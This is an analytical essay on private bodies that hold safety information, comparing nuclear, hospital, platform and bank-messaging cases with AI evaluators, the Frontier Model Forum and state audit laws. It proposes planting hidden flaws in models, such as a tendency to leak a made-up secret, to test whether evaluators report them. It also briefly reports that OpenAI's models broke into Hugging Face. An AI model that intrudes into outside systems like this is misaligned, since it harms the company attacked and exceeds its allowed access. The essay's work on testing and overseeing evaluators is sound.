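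Accurate evaluations might still fail to make AI safer. The owners of Gujarat's dirtiest plants had reason to fear closure, but a Californian developer can release a model despite an unfavorable report.

### An experiment with AI evaluators

Leading developers are too few to divide into two groups and compare the averages. Researchers could instead randomize individual evaluations, each covering one model and one danger. In half of the evaluations, the developer would choose and pay the evaluator. In the other half, a qualified evaluator would be assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a common pool. Within each half, a random selection of evaluators would learn in advance that a second team might repeat their work. The experiment could separate the effect of rechecks from that of assignment and payment, which the Gujarat experiment could not do.

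Researchers could plant flaws in some models so that they know the right answers. One such flaw could be a hidden tendency to reveal a harmless, made-up "secret" that the model is supposed to protect. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They thought rechecks were a good substitute in Gujarat, but planted flaws would suit AI better because a second team rechecking a model might be wrong too.

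| Measured in Gujarat | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Violations that auditors reported as compliance | Planted flaws that evaluators fail to report |
| Gap between the auditor's reading and the recheck | Disagreement between the first and second teams on real models, compared with disagreement between two independent second teams |
| Pollution after the audits | Whether the developer fixes the flaw before release |
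| Nothing, because auditors reported directly to the Board | Whether a custodian passes the finding to officials, how quickly and in what words |

Researchers would also need to count false alarms, since an evaluator who flagged every model as flawed would never miss a flaw. The test most directly relevant to the relocation argument is whether a custodian passes findings on. Researchers could send a custodian planted findings and count how many reached the officials who were supposed to receive them.

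An effect as large as the one on false reports in Gujarat would be fairly easy to detect. If assignment by the pool cut false clearances from 29% of evaluations to 5%, about 40 evaluations in each group would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. An effect half as large would require about 200 in each group. Both figures assume that the evaluations are independent, so the researchers would need more if the same few teams did most of them. Testing small models could make that many evaluations affordable.

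But a flaw in a small research model embarrasses nobody, so evaluators might readily report it and still go easy on a client's most important product. In a realistic test, developers would slip flawed models into ordinary evaluations without telling the evaluators. Gujarat's plants took part because their regulator notified them that the rules had changed, but AI developers would have to volunteer unless a government required them to participate.

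## Case histories from nuclear power, hospitals, online platforms and bank messaging

A planted finding could show whether a custodian passes on a warning this year, but not how decades of keeping an industry's secrets would change it. Four private bodies outside AI have long kept such secrets: a nuclear safety institute, a hospital accreditor, a database of extremist material and a network that carries messages between banks. In each case, outsiders eventually learned something about what the body knew or did.

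### Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. INPO sends a team to evaluate each plant about every two years and rates it from 1 (best) to 5. It also sends operators confidential reports on accidents and near misses. The plant's managers see the full evaluation and the industry's chief executives learn the ratings, but the public sees neither.

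The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls the arrangement unusual because the companies oversee INPO and also gave it ample authority to put pressure on them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains that they accepted this because, after Three Mile Island, another serious accident anywhere could have turned the country against every nuclear plant. Each company therefore had a stake in how the others ran their plants.

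INPO uses that shared interest at a yearly conference for senior executives. In a closed session, the chief executives see all the operators ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive ranked near the bottom is embarrassed in front of colleagues whose businesses his plant is endangering. The companies also insure their plants through a mutual insurer that requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so they can't realistically leave INPO.

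Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticized the managers of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees regards INPO as a success, but one that depended on the NRC. Executives listened to INPO partly because the NRC could close their plants.

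The NRC stations its own inspectors at the plants, so it does not depend on INPO for the facts, but it does leave some work to INPO, such as accrediting training programs. Critics thought the NRC left too much to the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that investigates government failures, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

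### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

On March 5, 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in the cooling water had eaten through more than six and a half inches of steel over an area of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold back the pressure, was still doing so. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* notes that the workers found the cavity by chance. The leak had gone on for more than four years, according to EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine.

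This case is awkward for admirers of INPO, whose evaluators would normally have visited the plant at least once in that time. In a later report to operators, INPO blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned that the problem might be broader. The public learned of the warning only because someone leaked the report to the New York Times (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). People living near other reactors had an obvious interest in knowing about it.

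But the government had also missed the danger, even though INPO had not withheld information from it. The working notes of an NRC task force, in NRC (2002), list several missed warnings. Staff knew there was boric acid on the lid but did not inspect it. A senior inspector at the plant knew about leaking flanges. The notes also cite no evidence that anyone had carried out a 1991 action plan. In late 2001 the NRC prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse for an inspection, then dropped it and let the plant run into February. *Davis-Besse* (2003), a presentation to the NRC's commissioners by the campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, called this a missed opportunity.

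At Davis-Besse, the NRC already had many of the facts and the power to act, yet it waited. Sending it INPO's files might have helped, but lack of data was not the main problem. The case is therefore weak support for the relocation argument, which depends on the premise that officials would have the facts if a private body did not hold them.

The two bodies differed more in what happened afterwards. The task force made 51 recommendations for the NRC itself, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Members of Congress asked for a separate investigation. The plant's owner paid the NRC a fine of more than $5 million and later paid $28 million to settle with federal prosecutors. INPO answered to its members, and its spokesman would not discuss the leaked report. The public could not have demanded a copy from the NRC, because the court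 in *Critical Mass v. NRC* had let the agency keep such reports secret.

Other industries, including medicine, refining and oil exploration, have considered copying INPO. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed reasons for caution in a presentation at Stanford. Nuclear companies had all lived through the same accident, which transformed the industry. They competed less because they served different regions, used nearly identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect from one another. Leading AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. A developer that learns of a rival's weakness may be more tempted to exploit it than to help.

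### Hospitals: the Joint Commission

Medical associations founded the Joint Commission in 1951 to inspect and accredit American hospitals. In 1965 Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, and let accredited hospitals qualify for its payments. Harvard Kennedy School's *Joint Commission Memo* credits this law with helping the Commission become a near monopoly. The accreditation works like one of Partnoy's regulatory licenses, because hospitals need it for the Medicare eligibility that the government attaches to it.

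Hospitals can now choose another accreditor or a state inspection, but most still pay the Joint Commission. In 2021 it accredited 2,922 of the roughly 3,500 hospitals that qualified for Medicare through accreditation, according to the *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare and approves the accreditors.

The Commission tells the public whether a hospital is accredited but little about what its inspectors found. Even when it is about to deny accreditation, it may say only that some condition "poses a threat to patients." ProPublica's *Accreditors Can Keep Their Hospital Inspection Reports Secret, Feds Decide* found that more than 99% of the 4,010 hospitals on the Commission's website were fully accredited and only eight were on track to lose accreditation. Those figures could mean that nearly all the hospitals were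 good or that the Commission was lenient.

### How often the accreditor missed serious problems

Until March 2020, state inspectors visited a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. If the state inspectors reported a serious deficiency and the accreditor had reported nothing comparable, CMS counted the hospital as a miss by the accreditor.

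| Joint Commission hospitals | Rechecked | State found a serious deficiency | Commission missed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 43 | 37 |
| October 2019 to early March 2020 | 26 | 11 | 10 |

CMS reports these misses as 42% and 38% of all the hospitals rechecked, including those where the state found nothing serious. Among hospitals where the state did find something serious, the Commission missed at least one problem in 86% of cases in 2019 and in 10 of 11 in 2020. An older study, GAO's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), reported that state inspectors had found deficiencies at 157 of 500 accredited hospitals and that the Commission had not identified 78% of those 157 as having deficiencies.

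These numbers probably make the Commission look worse than it was. CMS records a miss even if an inspector catches four serious problems and overlooks a fifth. Something may also break in the weeks between the two visits. Many of the misses concerned the building, including fire safety. In the 2020 sample, the Commission missed a serious problem with the building at 35% of hospitals and a problem with care or other safety matters at only 8% (two hospitals).

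The state inspectors are an imperfect standard too. In a 1979 comparison of the two kinds of inspection, GAO found that the Commission's inspectors had listed almost twice as many deficiencies as the states' inspectors, and that the Commission's tended to be more serious. Where both applied the same standards, they reported about the same number, but only 12% of those deficiencies appeared in both inspections. Two honest inspectors who notice different things will each seem to miss most of what the other finds. A large gap was good evidence of false reporting in Gujarat, but with hospitals it could also mean that inspection is unreliable whoever does it.

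### Whether accreditation helps patients

A 2018 study in the medical journal BMJ compared outcomes for 4.2 million Medicare patients at 4,400 hospitals, about three-quarters of which had private accreditation while the rest relied on state inspection. Among patients admitted for 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. For six kinds of surgery, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals had a slightly lower readmission rate for medical patients, while patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its rivals.

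Pellegrini (2019) replied for the American College of Surgeons, which helped found the Commission. He counted 170 published articles with statistical results on accreditation or certification, of which 135 favored it and four were negative. He also argued that studies should measure the outcomes that accreditation is meant to improve. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), a review of research from several countries, found that 15 of 24 studies of patient outcomes reported benefits and none reported overall harm.

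A count of favorable articles is weak evidence, because journals publish positive results more readily and some of the studies compared accredited hospitals with one another. But the BMJ study does not show that inspection is useless, since it compared private with public inspection and had no group of uninspected hospitals. Hospitals also chose their type of inspection, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Most relevant here, private accreditors did about as well as the states, which fits the finding that FINRA's brokers and the SEC's advisers misbehaved in similar ways. The study does not support the claims that private inspection is worse or that patients gain much by paying attention to the Commission's seal.

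### The attempt to publish hospital inspection reports

In April 2017 CMS proposed that accreditors post their inspection reports online. CMS already published its own hospital inspections, according to AHCJ's *CMS withdraws proposal that would have increased access to hospital inspection reports*, so what the public could read about a hospital depended on who had inspected it. Some states also released the Joint Commission's reports.

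According to *CMS proposal would make accreditation reports public* in Becker's ASC, the Commission said it strongly supported publishing reliable data on quality, but it fought the proposal. It argued that hospitals and accreditors improve safety by working together, and that publicity would damage this cooperation and harm patients. A smaller accreditor predicted that hospitals would go back to hiding their problems. Consumer groups, employers and Medicare's advisory commission supported publication.

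The Commission's argument is plausible, and the Frontier Model Forum makes a similar one about AI developers. But an accreditor whose clients dislike publicity also has a commercial reason to make it. The accreditors relied on prediction, though they could have tested the claim by checking whether hospitals concealed more from inspectors in the states that already released the reports.

CMS withdrew the plan that August because, it said, the Medicare statute bars it from disclosing accreditors' reports or making the accreditors disclose them (Healthcare Facilities Today, *CMS drops proposal to make survey reports public*). Senator Chuck Grassley read the statute the same way, and in a letter to CMS he asked what Congress would have to change to make the reports public (Grassley, 2017).

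This complicates the relocation argument, because elected legislators had written the secrecy into law and could remove it. CMS could obtain the findings, but patients, who had the most at stake, could not. A legislature that sets up a custodian for AI safety data could make the same mistake by protecting everything the custodian produces when only some of it is dangerous.

### New supervision of hospital accreditors

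Congress had given the Joint Commission its special status by statute, so CMS could not take it away. The title of GAO's 2004 report referred to this gap in the government's power. Congress ended that status in 2008, and the Commission must now apply for approval, which can last up to six years. According to Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress*, CMS renewed that approval in 2020 for only two years.

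CMS tightened its rules for accreditors again in June 2026. It was worried that accreditors sell consulting to the hospitals they inspect, often just before an inspection, and that some tell hospitals when the inspectors are coming. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) describes an accreditor as a private entity that profits from an inherently governmental function. From June 2027, the rules will limit this consulting and keep accreditors' staff away from facilities in which they or their close relatives have an interest. Accreditors that perform badly will have to submit a public correction plan, according to a CMS (2026) fact sheet.

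The rules also replace the second inspections, which CMS suspended in the pandemic and never resumed. Missouri Hospital Association's *CMS Finalizes Changes To Requirements for Accrediting Organizations* (2026) explains that state inspectors will instead accompany the accreditor's team and grade its work. Both teams will see the same hospital on the same day, so changes between visits will no longer count unfairly against the accreditor. But because the accreditor's staff will know they are being watched, the new check can show only whether they are able to find problems. The old one also gave some idea of whether they reported problems when they were alone with a paying client, which is the more important thing to know about a custodian of AI safety data.

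### Online platforms: a shared database of extremist material

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a shared database to help them find terrorist material, according to Just Security's *GIFCT Possibly the Most Important Acronym You've Never Heard Of*. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) now runs it. The database holds hashes, which are codes calculated from images or videos that work as digital fingerprints. When one company adds the hash of a propaganda film, the others can recognize copies that their own users upload.

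The companies had hesitated to build a central database of terrorist content. They already shared fingerprints of child abuse images, but people agree on what those are, while they disagree on who is a terrorist. An industry official predicted that once governments heard of a central database, "they would all come knocking". Douek (2020) recounts in *The Rise of Content Cartels* that the companies changed their minds after European legislators threatened to regulate them.

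Douek, a legal scholar, defines a content cartel as platforms working together to remove material or users without adequate oversight. She objects that only members know what is in the shared database or who added an entry. One company's mistake can spread to many others, and a person whose video is removed may never learn where the decision came from. Members need not remove every match, but small companies rarely have the staff to review matches, so the largest companies in effect decide for them. Companies can also cite the database to make a contestable judgment look like a technical fact.

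She does not want to abolish such cooperation. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, became popular with supporters of the Islamic State. He could not read Arabic and had few good options, so he considered blocking everything in that language. Joining GIFCT let him remove propaganda more selectively. Breaking up the large platforms would not have helped him, and it would not stop extremists from moving to whichever service is weakest.

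In March 2019, a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack online. GIFCT's members announced that they had added more than 800 new fingerprints. Douek notes that outsiders could not tell what that number meant. Some of the fingerprints might have come from legitimate news reports, and nobody knew what share of the altered copies of the video they covered. Reporting the figure also gave members an incentive to add entries, whether or not they were correct. GIFCT's first transparency report, published later that year, was about 1,500 words long and revealed little.

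Outsiders have sometimes caught errors in other blocking lists. In 2008 a British list of child abuse images included the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users could not edit Wikipedia at all, so millions of people could see that something had gone wrong. Errors in GIFCT's database are harder to notice because a wrong entry removes one video, and outsiders could not tell what the videos contained even from a full list of the fingerprints.

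GIFCT became a separate non-profit with its own executive director in 2020. It added an advisory committee that includes governments and civil society groups, and in 2021 it published an assessment of its effects on human rights that it had commissioned from a consultancy. It also began to disclose what kinds of material its database covers. Douek used this information in a 2021 presentation to point out that 72% of the database fell under the unclear category of "glorification" of terrorism. Douek also pointed out that people still had no remedy for mistakes.

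Its procedure for live attacks has won more praise. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* credits the procedure with helping to limit the spread of attackers' videos and manifestos, but says concerns about accountability persist. The reforms dealt mostly with who runs and advises the organization, and the companies still dominate its governing board. Douek had also asked for independent experts who could examine the decisions, and for a successful appeal on one platform to correct the entry for every platform.

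GIFCT did not take a power away from elected governments. The Constitution protects most of this speech, so American officials could not lawfully have ordered its removal. But governments could threaten the companies until they removed it "voluntarily", without any legislature having to vote for the removals or defend them. One shared database gives officials a convenient place to apply that pressure.

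### Bank messaging: SWIFT

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative owned by the banks that use it. It carries the messages in which one bank instructs another to make a payment, but does not move the money itself. The messages contain names, account numbers and amounts, and banks expected nobody else to read them. Thousands of banks joined because other banks had, and no rival network was close to its size.

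The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use SWIFT as a main example in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that networks like SWIFT tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a government with legal power over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an opponent off (the "chokepoint effect"). The government needs jurisdiction over the hub and officials who know how to exploit it, but the hub's owners don't have to want either outcome.

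SWIFT had resisted American requests for its data before 2001. After the September 11 attacks, the Treasury Department subpoenaed the data, and SWIFT could hardly refuse because it kept a copy of its messages at a data center in Virginia. American officials then searched the records for terrorists' payments. The banks' customers did not know until the New York Times revealed the program in June 2006. Officials defended the program as legal and valuable, and said it had helped catch an organizer of the 2002 Bali bombing.

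SWIFT did obtain some protections. According to the New York Times, its executives wanted to pull out in 2003 and stayed only after senior American officials agreed to new controls. SWIFT's representatives could then watch the searches and block improper ones. An outside firm, Booz Allen Hamilton, audited the program, but privacy groups doubted its independence because it was a large government contractor. A custodian that the government needs can evidently bargain, but SWIFT bargained in secret and without involving its customers.

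SWIFT also has public overseers, the central banks of the leading industrial countries, with Belgium's in charge. They had known about the subpoenas since 2002 but treated them as outside their job of protecting financial stability, and their duty of secrecy discouraged them from telling anyone. Belgium's government said it had not been told. The overseers had good access to SWIFT and the standing of public officials, but nobody had asked them to protect privacy.

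Once American access to SWIFT's messages became public, European authorities gained some control over it. Belgium's privacy regulator found in 2006 that SWIFT had broken data protection law. SWIFT then built a data center in Switzerland and, from the end of 2009, stopped storing messages sent within Europe in the United States, so American officials needed Europe's agreement to get them. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an interim deal by 378 votes to 196. It accepted a revised one that July, under which Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request. Europol's own data protection inspectors found the first requests too vague to check properly. They also learned that American officials had given some of the explanation orally, on condition that nobody take notes.

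The chokepoint effect followed in 2012, when the European Union, under pressure from the US Congress, ordered SWIFT to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks. After the United States abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, SWIFT again suspended several Iranian banks, although European governments now opposed the American sanctions.

The SWIFT case counts against private custody as a protection against the state. The American executive acquired a power over foreigners' data that it could not have built for itself, and those people's legislators had no say for more than eight years. SWIFT's owners did not themselves seize power from elected governments. A custodian that held information about the vulnerabilities of every leading AI model would be at least as attractive to an intelligence agency as SWIFT was, and it probably could not move its servers abroad.

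### Regulators, outside access and the ability to leave

| | Public regulator | What outsiders can check | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Strong: the NRC has its own inspectors and can close a plant | Almost nothing, apart from leaks | Almost nobody, because of the insurance |
| Joint Commission | Moderate: CMS approves it and can end its approval | How often it missed problems, though not most of its findings | Hospitals, which can switch accreditors or use the state |
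| GIFCT | None of its own | Totals and categories, but not entries | Member companies, though not their users |
| SWIFT | Central banks concerned with financial stability | Since 2010, Europol checks American requests | Banks in theory, but few could do without it |

A strong regulator seems to help most when it has its own information and a mandate that covers the problem. The NRC made INPO's advice hard to ignore, and when both failed at Davis-Besse, at least one of them had to explain itself in public. The central banks overseeing SWIFT also had formal standing and knew about the subpoenas, but they were monitoring a different kind of risk. An agency that supervises an AI custodian's cybersecurity or finances might likewise learn of a suppressed warning and consider it outside its remit.

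The public learned how often the Joint Commission missed serious problems, even though its reports stayed closed, because other inspectors checked the same hospitals and CMS published the totals. Nobody can calculate such a figure for INPO or GIFCT. This kind of check, which doesn't require opening the files, would suit AI safety data too, but it proved easy to lose. CMS stopped the inspections in an emergency and six years later replaced them with something else.

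The ability to leave can make a custodian better or worse, depending on who has it. INPO could be strict with its members because they could not leave, while hospitals that dislike a strict accreditor can hire another. That freedom does not protect patients, and competition has not obviously raised standards. The Commission's rival DNV missed serious deficiencies at three of seven hospitals in 2019 and six of nine in the next period, although these samples are tiny. SWIFT's users had no alternative, which made its data more complete and so more useful to the Treasury. SWIFT's ability to move the data out of American jurisdiction finally gave Europeans some influence.

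The four cases suggest what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Scholars and journalists wrote about these bodies because they were important and something striking had happened to them. Custodians that did their jobs uneventfully attract less attention, while those that successfully buried a warning are not recorded as failures, so it is unclear whether the selection makes failure look more or less common than it is. The bodies also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Nuclear plants became safer after 1979, for example, but INPO, tougher NRC rules and the memory of Three Mile Island all came at about the same time and affected every American plant, which leaves no comparison group. Estimating how often custodians fail would require a list of all such bodies, compiled before their outcomes were known, and enough access to their files to count the warnings they did not pass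 on.

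## AI safety data bodies as they stand in December 2026

Someone could still draw up such a list for AI in time, because there are few custodians and most have barely started work. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has circulated safety data among leading developers since 2025. California passed its verifier law in September 2026 but has not yet designated any verifiers, and the companies in the White House accord have until December 31 to hire their auditors.

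### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Sharing is voluntary and, for now, open only to members, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House accord but were not Forum members as of June 2026, so a warning about a SpaceX model would have to reach the other companies through another channel.

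The Forum had already tried this on a small scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes in biology and cybersecurity. It plans a trial with developers outside the Forum. Sharing with governments was part of its mandate from the start, but it has promised them further channels only "as needed".

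The update contains no figures. Outsiders don't know how many warnings members exchanged, whether all six contributed, or how long the repairs took.

The Forum has published the categories of information the agreement covers, but not the agreement's full text. It is therefore unclear whether a company that never contributes can keep receiving warnings, or what happens to a company that exploits a rival's weakness.

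The 2026 hack by OpenAI's models would be a good case to check. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported from company emails that OpenAI had ignored its own staff's concerns about model cybersecurity months before the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Offensive hacking and a model's capacity to act on its own are both capabilities of concern under the Forum's agreement, so OpenAI may have had something to share. If it warned the other members, five competitors knew about a danger that Hugging Face didn't. If it had a relevant finding and kept quiet, the channel failed to carry the kind of warning it exists for. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, if either did.

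Members have a stronger commercial reason to warn each other about copying. A company can use the answers of a more capable model to train a cheaper one, which is called distillation. Distillation without permission can transfer the abilities without the safeguards. The Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that distillation made the other threats worse, and he asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share about it under antitrust and export control law (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The danger is real, but members also lose customers to copied models, so many warnings about copying would not show that they are equally open about flaws in their own products.

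### The Forum and the government

The US government, like the Forum, receives safety data from developers. Meserole testified that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. He cites a Guardian report from May 2026 on an agreement that lets the government review some companies' models for national security before release. Officials who learn the facts this way don't depend on the Forum, so the relocation argument applies only weakly to the Forum. But a developer could tell its competitors more than it tells the government, and neither channel would reveal the difference.

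Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and he said he would not advocate specific measures, but this advice plainly suits the Forum. It may still be right, since new institutions take time to build. He also wanted clearer rules on when the public can obtain sensitive information that companies volunteer to the government. Courts have already given such information considerable protection.

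Meserole conceded that policymakers knew little about how quickly AI was improving at hacking, more than a year after the Forum's agreement. The evidence he gave was public, so it is hard to blame private custody for this. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that models would score 87% on a software engineering test a year later. Most leading models went on to score around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos scored 93%. Universities and companies had also published examples of AI systems finding previously unknown flaws in real software. Anyone in government who was surprised had overlooked published warnings, much as the nuclear regulator overlooked what it had on file about Davis-Besse. The episode still counts against the Forum, because Meserole described getting such information to policymakers as a main reason for having trusted channels.

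The hearing provided modest accountability because legislators could question the head of the Forum in public, though they would need to know which warning to ask about. The Forum is registered as a business association under the tax code, and nobody outside the industry has routine access to its exchanges.

### Whether members keep their promises better

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangers, share information and protect the files that make up a model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no criteria and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them. The Forum's six members took the top six places with an average score of 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

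The effect of Forum membership on behavior is almost impossible to separate from other differences between companies. Seven companies made the commitments in the first round, in July 2023, and six of them are the Forum's members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%. One company outside the Forum is too few to show whether joining made the members behave better, or whether large developers that volunteered early were already more careful.

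The scoring also favored members slightly. One criterion was whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks, and most companies that met it did so through the Forum. That criterion is worth only 3.3 percentage points, so it explains little of the 34-point gap. A larger problem is that Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published. A company that protected its models well but didn't say so publicly received no credit. This may have favored large companies, which have more staff to write reports.

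The study's evidence stops at the end of 2024, three months before the Forum's information-sharing agreement, so it cannot evaluate the agreement. For the period it covers, only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for giving the government non-public information, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. The Forum's other four members had published nothing to show that they did the same.

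### California's verifiers and auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's verifier law, SB 813, on September 9, 2026, together with a law on AI auditors, AB 1405 (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). SB 813 takes effect on January 1, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organization (IVO).

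An applicant will have to describe its qualifications and the tests it intends to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Working groups will advise on the criteria, and they must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state probably needs the engineers' knowledge, but including them means that developers will help decide who is qualified to assess them.

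AB 1405 covers a wider group. From January 1, 2029, anyone who audits the internal controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws must first join a state registry. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines these audits by their link to state law, so an evaluator that only tests whether a model can help with a weapon, without assessing the developer's legal compliance, may not have to register.

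The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and neither law requires anyone to send the findings to the state. The report must list the deficiencies the auditor found and anything it could not examine. The auditor must keep the report and the supporting evidence for ten years, so investigators could learn after a disaster what the auditor had known. Before a disaster, the state can demand information from an auditor if someone reports a possible violation, but only to find out whether the auditor broke the registry's rules.

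Anyone will be able to report misconduct through the state's website. The auditor's staff are the most likely to know of any, and AB 1405 forbids auditors to retaliate against employees who report it. This protection covers only information that the auditor has broken the rules. An employee who reports that a developer ignored a dangerous finding from a properly conducted audit would need protection from some other law.

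The auditor must not have a financial or business interest that would impair its independence, although it may accept a reasonable fee. It may not audit its own work or assign anyone who, as the developer's employee, had significant responsibility for the matter in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could join the developer soon after giving it a favorable report.

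An earlier version would also have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information in most cases. The final text has no such ban, so an auditor's freedom to warn someone will depend mainly on its contract and, for accountants, on professional rules.

The agency can revoke the registration of an auditor that breaks the law and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest its removal. Complaints about licensed accountants go to the state's accountancy board. The public has no similar way to contest an auditor's decision to say nothing.

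### The legal protection that California removed

The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given private bodies much more power. The attorney general could have designated them to certify AI models. People injured by a model while it was certified could have won damages from its developer, or from a company using it, only by proving intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious problems in certified self-driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could have recovered nothing from the company or the developer.

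A certificate with that effect would have been a very valuable regulatory license in Partnoy's sense. The bill's sponsor, an organization called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and expected only a handful of bodies to qualify. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. It also questioned who would check the certifiers, since they would audit their own independence and the attorney general might lack the capacity to "continuously monitor the monitors". Fathom's interest in the outcome is a good reason for someone else to set the entry requirements, though it doesn't make private verification a bad idea.

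In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. That presumption is also gone, leaving only the rule that an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it. This greatly reduces an IVO's power, but it also gives developers less reason to hire one. Since developers don't have to use IVOs, California may end up with verifiers that behave well but see very little.

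The legislature also dropped a planned public body. As of June 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member commission, including the attorney general or a designee, to write standards for auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The Chamber also feared that the commission's standards would in effect be regulations, written without the usual procedures for public comment and judicial review. These concerns were reasonable, but the final law leaves the standards to an agency that mostly runs the state's own administration, with no specialist body to help it.

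The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the final bills because California would add its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports.

### Audits that officials can read

Illinois uses private auditors too, but it gives officials access to their findings. Governor JB Pritzker signed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers. The bill the Illinois legislature passed applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the auditor's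 report, and the developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

This is a counterexample to the claim that private custody keeps the facts from public officials. A developer still picks its auditor, but officials can read the report without waiting for a complaint. The main limitation is that the auditor assesses whether the developer has followed the law and has adequate internal controls, so it may not independently test how dangerous a model is. A developer with a poor safety plan could comply fully and still have a dangerous model.

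In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would go further. CAISI would license IVOs and could revoke their licenses. It would also receive their audit results, refer problems to the attorney general and publish combined findings. Each large frontier developer would have to retain an IVO and show it unredacted records. The government would then know much of what the IVOs know, which would reduce the IVOs' real authority even though their formal role would grow.

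The draft is not law, and its prospects looked poor in the fall. Duball reported at the end of September that President Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. California has also repeatedly declined to require audits. An early version of SB 53, the state's disclosure law, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, with the results going to the attorney general, but legislators removed that requirement.

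### The White House accord

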